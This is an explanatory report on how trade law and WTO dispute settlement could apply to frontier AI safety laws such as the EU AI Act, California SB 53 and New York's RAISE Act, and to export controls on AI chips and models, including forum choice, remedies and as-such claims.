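# Trade disputes over frontier AI safety rules and export controls

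## What the disputes are about and how trade law works

Governments have begun to restrict the most capable AI models, and the chips that developers train them on, to protect public safety and national security. These restrictions also affect foreign companies, because developers sell models across borders and a few economies make the chips. Those companies' home governments can object that a restriction breaks a trade commitment. Most such commitments are in the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), where 166 members negotiate trade rules and bring disputes about them. Others are in bilateral and regional agreements.

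In trade law, a "measure" is any act or omission of a government that another government can challenge, such as a law, a licensing practice or even a single decision. A measure on AI usually rests on a premise, for example that models above a certain size can cause catastrophic harm. The central legal question is whether another government can challenge that premise in a trade dispute, or only the way the law is written and applied.

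### Safety rules

A safety rule sets conditions for developing or selling a model at home. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the Act's two thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^23 operations, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose, and its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25, the Act presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission is reviewing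 the higher threshold and can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Older accounts of the Act give different dates because an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable.

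The enforcement powers matter more to a trading partner than the paperwork. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Taking a foreign model off the market is one of the clearest trade restrictions a regulator can impose. So far the Office has done much less. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal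 proceedings.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of these models that earn more than $500 million a year must publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers how the company decides whether a model could cause catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it secures unreleased models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

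New York's RAISE Act can also apply to developers abroad, because it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
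|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^23 for basic duties, over 10^25 for systemic risk | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million a year for the fullest duties | $500 million a year for the fullest duties |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days by severity, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
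| Outside evaluation | In the voluntary code, with exceptions | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any |
| In application | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

None of the three laws requires a developer to wait for a government test before selling a model. A foreign government that objected to either state law would bring its complaint against the United States, which is responsible at the WTO for its states' laws.

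The thresholds are neutrally worded, but a threshold set in operations can still apply almost entirely to one country's firms. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both companies in the top group are American. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used.

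The California Legislature also wrote its premise into the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which refer to advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risk. The legislature added that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A complainant could quote that second finding against the threshold, since the legislature concedes there that training computation is an imperfect sign of danger.

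### Export controls

An export control restricts sending goods, software or technology abroad, either by banning it or by requiring a licence. It hurts foreign buyers, whereas a safety rule hurts foreign sellers. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the limits several times. A control imposed by one country can be effective because supply is so concentrated. Many of the goods and services that AI depends on come from a small number of economies, according to the WTO secretariat's report *Trading with Intelligence* (2025).

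Controls on models themselves are newer. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the models became available again on 1 July. The directive is harder to classify under trade law than a ban on shipping chips because it restricted access to a model and no physical goods crossed a border.

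### The agreements and their basic duties

Four WTO agreements matter most here. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, including chips. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those a supplier in one country delivers over a network to a customer in another. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds rules for technical regulations, which are mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or related production methods. It also covers conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement. The agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect copyright and trade secrets, among other things, and becomes relevant when a regulator wants to examine the inside of a model.

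GATT imposes three main duties. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a country that gives an advantage to the products of one trading partner must give it to the like products of every WTO member. A licensing rule that lets chips go freely to one member but blocks them from going to another raises a most-favoured-nation issue. National treatment forbids a country to treat imported products already on its market less favourably than like domestic ones. The ban on quantitative restrictions, in GATT Article XI, forbids members to prohibit or limit imports or exports through quotas, licences and similar means, but it does not cover tariffs and taxes. Article XI is the natural starting point for challenging a chip export control because it covers exports as well as imports.

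GATS is looser than GATT. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to services generally, except where members have listed exemptions. But national treatment and market access bind a member only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, and only on the terms stated there. GATS also has no general counterpart to GATT's ban on export restrictions. The TBT Agreement is stricter than either in one respect, because even a technical regulation that treats everyone alike must not restrict trade more than necessary to meet a legitimate aim.

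A measure that breaches a trade rule may still be allowed under an exception. General exceptions excuse measures taken for listed public aims, such as protecting life or public order, and security exceptions excuse measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security interests. The complainant has to show the breach, and the defending government then has to show that an exception covers the measure.

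Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a chipmaker or an AI developer can only lobby its own government to file one. The complaining government first requests consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, normally of three people, to report on whether the measure breaks the WTO agreements. WTO members adopt the report unless all of them, the winner included, agree to reject it. Before adoption, either party can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, but every seat there is vacant, so an appeal can leave the case without a final ruling. A government that loses under an adopted report gets a reasonable period to bring its measure into line. If the two sides disagree about whether it has done so, they may go before another panel. If it has not complied, the winner can seek permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs.

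### A good, a service or a file of numbers

Much depends on which trade agreement applies, and AI models don't fit neatly into either goods or services. Trade in AI could be both, according to the trade lawyer Takemasa Sekine in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*. AI inside a reception robot or an automated vehicle crosses the border as part of a good, and few would dispute that GATT applies. AI that forms part of a telecommunications or education service, or that supplies information to a remote user, looks like a service. Some products can be supplied either way. Sekine gives the example of car navigation, which a driver can buy as a device or get as a phone app, and trade lawyers have not settled which rules govern it.

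A frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, can take all of these forms. It is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the system turns an input into an output. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which resembles a service. A manufacturer can ship it installed in a machine. The hardest case to classify is a download, where the developer publishes the file for anyone to use, perhaps for free, and the user runs it like a tool bought in a shop.

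Sekine notes that the EU sides with the countries that would apply GATS even to services that could also be delivered as tangible goods. The EU's AI Act, however, treats AI systems largely as products. High-risk systems must carry the CE marking, the conformity label also used on toys and machinery, and importers have their own duties. A complainant who wanted the stricter rules on goods to apply could cite the Act's wording in support.

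### What panels have decided, and a law to test the rules on

As far as the public record shows, no WTO panel had ruled on an AI safety rule or an export control on AI chips by early December 2026. The closest case is China's December 2022 complaint against the US chip controls (DS615), which has not produced a panel report. Governments have fought over technology rules by other means, including US tariff pressure. The WTO also has no body dedicated to AI. In May 2026, the European Parliament's resolution *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* called for a WTO working group on AI.

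Legal opinion on AI measures rests on treaty text and on rulings about other subjects. Sekine draws on disputes over beef sales in Korea, online gambling in the United States and Russian restrictions on goods in transit. Sekine concludes that the AI Act may well breach GATS market-access commitments but that the EU could probably justify the breach under the general exceptions. This reading is reasonable, but it is one scholar's and predates any enforcement against model providers. It also assumes that the Act does not discriminate, because its text does not distinguish by nationality, though Sekine acknowledges that a neutrally worded law can still discriminate in practice.

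A hypothetical law illustrates that problem. Its main clause bars developers from selling or remotely offering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a state evaluator has tested it, which takes 90 days. The text is the same for domestic and foreign developers, but every current domestic model happens to fall below the threshold.

This example law takes its threshold from California's SB 53 but, unlike SB 53, requires an outside test before a developer can sell a model. The law's premise is that models trained with more than 10^26 operations can cause catastrophic harm. Its rules are the same for all developers, but every developer now in the 90-day wait is foreign. A complainant could accept the premise and object only to the length of the wait, or to an evaluator who tests one country's models more slowly than another's. It could also argue that a domestic model just under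 the threshold is as dangerous as the foreign models above it, which comes close to disputing the premise.

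## Choosing where to complain and what a ruling can enforce

A government that objects to another country's AI law can bring a case at the WTO or, if the two share a regional trade agreement, before a panel under that agreement. Raising the matter in a WTO committee is cheap and quick, but the committee cannot issue a ruling. Whether a complaint can end in a binding decision depends mainly on which two governments are involved. China and the European Union can obtain binding WTO decisions against each other. If a WTO panel rules against the United States, however, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges, and leave the complainant without a ruling it can enforce.

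### The available forums

| Forum | Who can use it | How long it takes | Whether the respondent can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel | Any WTO member, against any other | 60 days of consultations, then six to nine months on paper and often well over a year in practice | It can refuse the first request for a panel, and it can stall the ruling by appealing |
| USMCA, Chapter 31 | The United States, Mexico and Canada | 75 days of consultations, then about six months once the panellists are in place | No, and there is no appeal |
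| CPTPP, Chapter 28 | Its Pacific members and the United Kingdom | 60 days of consultations, then about six months once the panellists are in place | No, and there is no appeal |
| WTO committee | Any WTO member | Until the next meeting, usually a few months at most | No, but the committee cannot rule |

The Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the WTO agreement on procedure, lets a respondent block the complainant's first request for a panel. The second request succeeds unless every member at the meeting opposes it. In January 2026, India blocked China's request for a panel on Indian battery and car incentives, and the WTO set up the panel the next month, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

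Panels are slow. China complained about EU duties on its electric cars in November 2024. Both sides then asked for more time, and the panel does not expect to finish before the second quarter of 2027, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China*. That is at least 29 months after the complaint. A frontier model seldom stays at the frontier for half that long, so a model that prompts a complaint will probably be obsolete before the panel reports.

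Regional panels are usually quicker. The CPTPP, a trade pact, includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. New Zealand asked for a CPTPP panel on Canada's dairy quotas in November 2022 and had a ruling by September 2023. Under the USMCA, the United States asked for a panel on Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn in August 2023 and won in December 2024. The USMCA also stops a respondent from stalling a case by refusing to agree on panellists, which was possible under its predecessor, NAFTA. A regional agreement may also contain duties that the WTO agreements lack, such as limits on government demands for source code. But both pacts make the complainant choose one forum for a dispute and stay with it.

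A regional ruling does not guarantee compliance either. Mexico and Canada won a USMCA case in December 2022 over how to count the North American content of a car, and more than two years later the United States had still not changed its method. The agreement lets a winner suspend trade benefits without anyone's permission, but a country that depends heavily on the US market may hesitate to do so.

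WTO committees are most useful before a law is final. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act with "Made in EU" conditions for public support. China raised the proposal in the WTO's committee on investment measures in April and in its Council for Trade in Goods in May, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. To bring the complaint to a panel, China would normally have had to wait for the act to pass. A government worried about an AI safety bill could likewise raise it in the committee on technical barriers to trade while legislators can still change a threshold without admitting that they broke a rule.

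### The vacant Appellate Body

WTO members adopt a panel report almost automatically unless one side appeals. If one does, the DSU forbids them to consider adoption until the appeal is over. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has not had three since 11 December 2019. An appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, therefore never ends, so the report stays unadopted and the complainant cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

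Members fill Appellate Body seats by consensus, so a single government can keep them empty. The United States blocked appointments for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). By the meeting on 24 November, the count had reached 102, and 132 members were sponsoring the proposal to start appointments (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). At that meeting, the United States argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never negotiated, and said it had already listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Colombia replied for the sponsors that reform talks do not release members from their duty to fill vacancies.

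Maruyama and Wolff (2023) describe the US grievances more specifically in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*. Both are former US trade officials, and Wolff was also a deputy director-general of the WTO. They report that the United States originally complained that the Appellate Body had limited the use of anti-dumping duties and similar trade remedies, and had made it harder to act against subsidies that pass through state-owned enterprises. A newer obstacle is that panels since 2019 have reviewed claims of national security, which the United States regards as a matter for each country alone. Maruyama and Wolff describe US discontent as bipartisan, so a change of administration would probably not end the blockage. The security issue also matters for AI, because the United States defends its chip controls on security grounds.

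Other governments have also used the vacancy. Maruyama and Wolff counted 15 appeals into the void by January 2023, and Naidu put the number above thirty by July 2026, more than half of them by developing countries. Many cases still end normally. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Governments can also use a report as leverage in negotiations before members adopt it. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked members to postpone a decision on a July 2026 report about Türkiye's measures on Chinese electric vehicles so that they can keep negotiating.

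### The substitute appeal system

Some members have worked around the vacancy by using arbitration, which the DSU allows if both governments in a dispute agree. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020, participants commit to using arbitration for appeals between them instead of the Appellate Body. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, hear the appeal. Their award binds the parties without a vote of the membership, and the usual WTO rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

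Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Members include China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not the United States. South Korea, Taiwan and India are also missing from the list of participants in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). South Korea and Taiwan matter for AI because their companies make many of the most advanced chips.

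China could therefore take the EU's AI Act to a final WTO ruling, and the EU could do the same with a Chinese rule on AI models. Neither could count on a final ruling against a US export control or a US state's safety law. The United States could not count on one against the EU either, because the EU has made no MPIA promise to it and could appeal a US victory to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. The EU did something similar in November 2025, when it and Indonesia, which is also outside the MPIA, both appealed a panel report on steel duties.

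Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under the MPIA by March 2026. The WTO's director-general argued then that its success is better judged by the participants' commitment not to appeal into the void. That commitment is valuable, but nobody has yet tested it on a measure that a major power considers vital to its security.

### A win without a ruling: the clean-energy credits case

China's complaint DS623 shows what happens when the respondent is outside the MPIA. It concerned the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that offered larger tax credits to clean-energy projects built with American steel and components.

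- **26 March 2024:** China requests consultations.
- **15 July 2024:** China requests a panel. Members defer the first request on 26 July and establish the panel on 23 September.
- **3 October 2025:** China drops its claims about a tax credit for electric cars, which Congress has ended.
- **30 January 2026:** The panel finds for China on the remaining credits and recommends that the United States withdraw them by 1 October 2026.
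- **23 February 2026:** The United States appeals, and adoption of the report comes off the members' agenda.
- **1 October 2026:** The recommended date passes.

The United States did not contest the breach. Its only defence for the remaining credits was an exception for public morals, which the panel rejected. As of early December 2026, the public record does not show that the United States has withdrawn any credits in response to the report or that the WTO has authorised China to retaliate. USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* lists the case as pending. Only one credit ended during the case, and Congress ended it before the panel had finished its work.

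The American Society of International Law's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* presents the US choice as withdrawing the incentives by October or facing Chinese countermeasures. The appeal blocked countermeasures under WTO law, since members cannot authorise them on an unadopted report. China could still retaliate without authorisation. The EU passed a law for this situation in 2021, which lets it retaliate when an opponent appeals to the non-functioning Appellate Body and refuses arbitration.

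The October date came from a special WTO rule that requires a panel to set a deadline for withdrawing a prohibited subsidy. The panel's separate recommendation on the GATT breach, quoted by Third World Network, was only that the United States bring the credits into conformity. A ruling against an AI safety rule or a chip control would normally include this second kind of recommendation.

### What a winner can get

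If WTO members adopt a report against the example law, which requires a 90-day test before sale, the respondent must change the law but owes nothing for sales that foreign developers have already lost. The two sides can agree on a compliance period, or an arbitrator can set one, normally of no more than 15 months.

The respondent chooses how to comply, and its choice may not give the winner what it wanted. If the panel objected only that all the models in the queue were foreign, the legislature could lower the threshold until domestic models had to wait as well. That might end the discrimination while leaving the foreign developer with the same 90-day wait.

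If the respondent has not complied when the period ends, the winner can negotiate compensation, usually better market access elsewhere, though the respondent does not have to offer any. If they cannot agree, the winner can ask to suspend some of its own obligations towards the respondent. Members grant the request unless all of them oppose it. If the respondent disputes the amount, arbitrators set it, and their decision cannot be appealed. This retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. The winner should first retaliate in the same sector, then elsewhere under the same agreement, and turn to another agreement only if those options would not be practical or effective.

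Arbitrators generally measure the harm by comparing actual trade with the trade that would have taken place if the respondent had complied. Much of the argument is about how to estimate the second figure. Suppose a foreign provider releases one new model a year and would sell access worth $2 million a day in the regulating country. It has nothing else to sell there during the wait and never recovers the lost sales. Under the example law, it sells for 275 days and earns $550 million.

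| What compliance would have meant | Days on sale | Sales | Annual loss from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test before sale | 365 | $730 million | $180 million |
| A 30-day test | 335 | $670 million | $120 million |
| The same 90-day test, extended to domestic models | 275 | $550 million | None |

The size of the retaliation thus depends on what the panel found wrong. A complainant that persuades the panel that the test is unjustified can claim the full $180 million. One that accepts that the test is justified and challenges only the length of the wait gets two-thirds of that, and one that wins only on discrimination may get nothing.

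The assumptions about customers matter just as much. If the provider could still sell $1.2 million a day of last year's model during the wait, it would lose only $0.8 million a day, and the figure in the middle row would fall from $120 million to $48 million. The provider would not receive even the full amount, because the complainant's government would instead raise tariffs on some unrelated product. If litigation took three years, the provider would lose $360 million in sales, at $120 million a year, and nobody would repay it.

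### Antigua's award against the United States

In a real case, *US – Gambling*, the gap between claim and award was even wider. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that US laws shut out its online betting companies. It won in 2005, and in 2007 a second panel found that the United States had not complied. Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, assuming that a compliant United States would have opened its whole market for remote gambling. The United States put the harm at $500,000. The arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, and they awarded $21 million a year, 0.6% of what Antigua had asked for.

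Antigua imports too little from the United States for tariffs to hurt anyone but its own consumers. The arbitrators therefore allowed it to retaliate by suspending its obligations under the agreement on intellectual property, for example by letting local companies sell American films or software without paying the owners. WTO members gave the final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua has threatened several times to retaliate this way, but there is no public record of it doing so. A small country shut out of a large AI market could ask for the same remedy and direct it at software, which would probably worry the respondent more than a tariff would.

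Naidu argues that most WTO members cannot enforce a ruling they win against the United States or the EU, because their markets are too small for retaliation to hurt. China is one of the few developing countries with a large enough market. Restoring the Appellate Body would make more rulings final, but it would not help members with small markets enforce them.

### Complaints about lawful measures

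WTO law also allows a "non-violation" complaint, in which a government argues that a lawful measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect from a concession, typically a lower tariff. Suppose a country promises duty-free entry for AI servers and years later forbids their use with untested models. The exporting country could argue that the promise has lost much of its value and that nobody could have foreseen the new law. It would not have to deny that the models are dangerous. If it won, the importing country could keep the law but would be expected to offer some adjustment in return.

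Governments seldom bring these complaints. The United States lost the best-known WTO example in 1998, over Kodak's access to the Japanese film market. Maruyama and Wolff nevertheless want to build on the idea for disputes about national security. They propose that panels not decide whether a security exception justifies a measure. Instead, any member hurt by the measure could immediately "rebalance" by withdrawing trade concessions from the country that imposed it.

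Maruyama and Wolff's case is mostly practical. A government that believes a measure protects its security will not drop it because a trade panel disagrees, so adverse rulings damage the WTO without changing policy. Large economies already retaliate. When the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium in the name of security, the EU relabelled them as safeguards, emergency tariffs to which WTO rules allow a response. Maruyama and Wolff also considered letting countries opt out of security cases, but they feared that injured members would then retaliate without limit.

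They find support in the negotiations of 1947. When a Dutch delegate worried that the security exception might be a very large loophole, the American delegate John Leddy replied that it should not permit measures with a commercial purpose. He later explained that nobody could challenge a security measure as a violation, but that a country it harmed should still have a right to some redress. A working party repeated the point in January 1948. This is good evidence that the drafters expected harmed countries to have some redress, but weaker evidence that they wanted no review at all. Recent panels have cited the same negotiations as a reason to check whether a government has met the exception's conditions.

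To the objection that their plan would multiply security claims, Maruyama and Wolff reply that countries are already tempted to make such claims and that an automatic penalty would restrain them. The main objection is that rebalancing works only for countries with enough market power to make it hurt. Naidu makes that criticism of WTO retaliation in general, and it is stronger where retaliation is the only remedy. If the United States cut off AI chips to a small economy, that economy could raise tariffs on American goods with little effect on the United States.

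Harm from chip controls would also be hard to measure in the usual way, which suits a seller that has lost a market. A country that cannot buy chips has lost purchases, while the country that imposed the control has lost the exports. Negotiators would have to agree on another measure, such as the extra cost of inferior chips or the value of the AI services the country could not build. And a control adopted purely to protect a government's own chipmakers would cost that government no more than one that kept chips out of weapons programmes, because no panel could examine which purpose the control served.

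## Attacking the law itself, its application or its premise

Unless a government pleads national security, panels routinely examine why it adopted a measure and whether its reasons hold up, so a complainant can argue that the premise of an AI safety law is false. It will seldom win on that argument alone, because WTO rulings on health measures let a government act on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. A complainant usually does better to argue that the law goes further than its premise justifies, or that officials apply it unfairly. These are inferences from disputes over asbestos, beef and anti-dumping duties, since no panel has ruled on catastrophic AI risk.

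### Claims against a law and claims against its use

In an "as such" claim, a government argues that a law's own terms break a trade obligation, however officials apply it. In an "as applied" claim, it argues that a particular use of the law breaks one. A foreign government that objects to the example law's 90-day wait for a state evaluator's test would challenge the law as such and could rely largely on its text. If the evaluator took 150 days to test a model from that government's country and 90 days to test a rival company's, the government could object to the difference with an as applied claim, but it would need evidence about both tests.

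A government that loses an "as applied" claim has to correct one decision, and by then the AI model in question may be obsolete. If it loses an "as such" claim, it has to change the law, which also helps the developer's next model. The ruling does not change the law automatically. In the United States, for example, a WTO ruling has no direct legal effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)*.

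In *US – Sunset Review* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body explained why it allows "as such" claims. Trade rules protect current trade as well as the predictability companies need to plan future trade. If governments could challenge a rule only each time officials applied it, they would have to keep bringing the same case. But panels presume that governments legislate in good faith, and the Appellate Body has called "as such" claims "serious challenges".

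### Laws that permit a breach without requiring one

Many AI laws leave officials a choice. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows the Commission to ask for a model's withdrawal but does not require it to. Trade panels that ruled before the WTO's founding in 1995 held that a law can break the rules as such only if it mandates a violation, according to a digest of rulings from the WTO (2014). If a law merely allowed officials to discriminate, there was no violation until they did so.

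The WTO panel in *US – Section 301* (2000) rejected the idea that one rule could cover every discretionary law. The EU had challenged a US statute that gave the US Trade Representative 18 months from the request for consultations to determine whether another country was denying American trade rights. WTO cases often take longer than that, as 17 of the first 26 that led to rulings had. WTO members have promised not to determine for themselves that another member has broken the rules before the WTO process ends. The United States replied that the statute required the Trade Representative only to decide whether there was a violation, not to find one.

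The panel answered with a story about two farmers who, after years of quarrels over trespassing, agree always to go to the police and the courts. One of them then puts up a sign on the boundary warning that trespassers may be shot on sight. He has not shot anyone, and the sign does not commit him to doing so, but he has broken the spirit of the agreement. The panel thought a statute that reserves a government's right to act unilaterally has a similar "chilling effect", because other governments may give in to the threat, and companies may buy extra insurance or stop trading. Whether a law breaks a rule by leaving a government this discretion therefore depends on what that rule guarantees.

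The United States still won. The president had submitted a statement, which Congress approved, that the administration would base such findings on WTO rulings. The panel held that this lawfully removed the threat. A government with a broad power to block unsafe AI models could similarly protect itself by adopting a binding rule on how it will use that power. But the panel added that officials cannot fix a law by promising to disobey it. The example law requires a test of every model above the threshold, so an official's assurance that friendly countries' models may skip the test would not help.

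Later in 2000, in *US – 1916 Act*, the Appellate Body confirmed that governments could challenge anti-dumping legislation as such. The United States had argued that its statute was discretionary, partly because prosecutors could decide whether to bring a case. The Appellate Body found that this kind of discretion would not protect the law from challenge even under the old distinction between mandatory and discretionary laws, and it left open whether that distinction still mattered.

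*US – Sunset Review* extended "as such" claims to guidance. Japan had challenged a US Commerce Department bulletin on how to review anti-dumping duties after five years. The panel dismissed the claims because the bulletin was not binding. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, noting that the panel had read only the introductory language and ignored evidence that the department followed the bulletin in every review. It held that no type of instrument is exempt from challenge and warned against applying the mandatory/discretionary distinction mechanically. Japan did not obtain a finding that the bulletin broke WTO rules, but the ruling matters for AI because AI regulators put much of the detail in guidelines.

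Later rulings are not fully consistent. Grossman and Wauters, in *United States*, criticise a 2004 ruling for restoring a rigid line between mandatory and discretionary laws. In 2014 an Indian claim against US rules failed after the Appellate Body stressed the discretion they left to officials. IELP Blog's *A Brief Update on the Mandatory/Discretionary Distinction* (2014) reproduces the passage. Two years later, in *EU – Biodiesel*, the Appellate Body said that a panel had read too much into it. It said that discretion did not rule out an "as such" claim, and that what the complainant had to prove would vary with the measure and the obligation. Argentina lost that part of the case because it had not shown that the EU law restricted "in a material way" the officials' ability to comply. IELP Blog's *Mandatory / Discretionary Distinction in EU* (2016) suggests that a law might do so if it gives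 officials clear instructions, leaves them little leeway and leads to a fairly obvious violation.

The example law fits that description, at least if the wait itself is a breach. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn does not, and a complainant could probably challenge it only after the Commission used it. Because the Appellate Body is vacant, nobody can settle the general question for all WTO members.

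### Proving an unwritten policy

A government may also follow a policy that it has never written down. The EU's case against China over anti-suit injunctions (DS611) shows that a complainant can challenge such a policy and win. The case arose from disputes over patents that any maker of mobile phones has to use. Patent owners usually promise to license these patents on fair terms, but they and the phone makers often disagree about what is fair. From August 2020, Chinese courts ordered patent owners in five cases not to pursue certain legal action in other countries, and refused to do so in a sixth. In one of the five, the court threatened a fine of 1 million yuan a day.

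The EU challenged the five orders and an alleged unwritten policy behind them. To win a claim against an unwritten policy, a complainant must show exactly what the policy requires, that the government is responsible for it, and that it applies generally and to future cases. China denied that the EU had met this standard. The panel found that the EU had, and declined to rule on the five orders separately because those findings would only repeat its findings on the policy, according to World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China IPR Dispute*.

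But the panel also found that the policy did not break the substantive patent rules that the EU cited. Both sides appealed under the MPIA, the substitute appeal system. On 21 July 2025, almost three and a half years after the case began, the arbitrators upheld the finding that the policy existed and reversed much of the rest, as Kanth (2025) reported. They held that a member must protect patents at home without frustrating other members' systems of protection, and that the Chinese policy broke this duty.

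China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy by a notice of 23 September 2025. China IPR's *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports that ordinary searches of the court's websites in April 2026 did not turn up the notice, though no new injunctions of this kind were known to have been issued since the ruling. It adds that official Chinese material still described such injunctions approvingly. A complainant that defeats an unwritten policy may have trouble checking that the policy has ended.

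Lawyers also disagree about how far the award should guide later cases. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises the duty not to frustrate other countries' systems as a worrying expansion of what members agreed to. Comparative Patent Remedies (2025) doubts that an arbitration award can bind later panels any more than an Appellate Body report would, and suggests it may carry less weight. The finding on proof is better supported, because the panel and the arbitrators agreed on it and it follows earlier rulings.

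A complainant could bring the same kind of claim against an AI licensing practice. Suppose an evaluator publishes no policy but takes 150 days to test each model from one country and 90 days to test each model from anywhere else. The complainant could use this pattern, along with officials' statements and instructions, to prove a general rule. One exception would not necessarily defeat the claim, as the sixth Chinese case shows. But there are so few frontier models that a panel might see three or four slow tests as coincidence.

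### Five parts of a law that a complainant can dispute

Whichever kind of claim it brings, a complainant can dispute a measure's aim, level of protection, factual premise, choice of means or application. The WTO Appellate Body dealt with most of these in *EC – Asbestos* (2001). France had banned asbestos because the fibres cause cancer, and Canada, which exported asbestos, challenged the ban.

A panel can find that a law's aim is not one the relevant exception lists, or that the government's stated aim is not its real one, but it will not rule that preventing a catastrophe is a bad aim. To identify the real aim, it would look at the law's text, structure and history, and at how the law works in practice. The general exceptions in GATT cover protecting human life, which easily includes preventing catastrophic harm, but they do not cover helping domestic developers catch up.

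**Level of protection.** Governments decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. France wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease completely, and the Appellate Body accepted this even though the substitute fibres might also carry some risk. A government could refuse to accept even a small chance of an AI catastrophe while tolerating thousands of road deaths a year. But it must state its level of protection precisely. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the Appellate Body said that a panel may otherwise infer the level from the measure. If a law leaves dangerous models just below its threshold untested, a panel may infer a lower level than the law's sponsors claim.

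**Factual premise.** A panel can examine the evidence for a risk, but only to decide whether the government had a sound basis for its view, not to substitute its own. In the dispute over France's asbestos ban, Canada argued that the panel had to quantify the risk for itself and could not simply rely on the French authorities' hypotheses. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the GATT exception for health allows risk to be assessed qualitatively. That helps AI regulators, who have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a probability.

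**Choice of means.** A panel can examine the choice of means much more closely, using the necessity test. It weighs how much the measure contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive alternative. The more important the interest, the more readily a panel will accept a measure as necessary. Canada proposed "controlled use", meaning rules for handling asbestos safely, as an alternative to France's ban. The Appellate Body rejected this because the controls might not work, especially among builders and people doing home repairs. France did not have to accept an alternative that continued the risk it wanted to halt.

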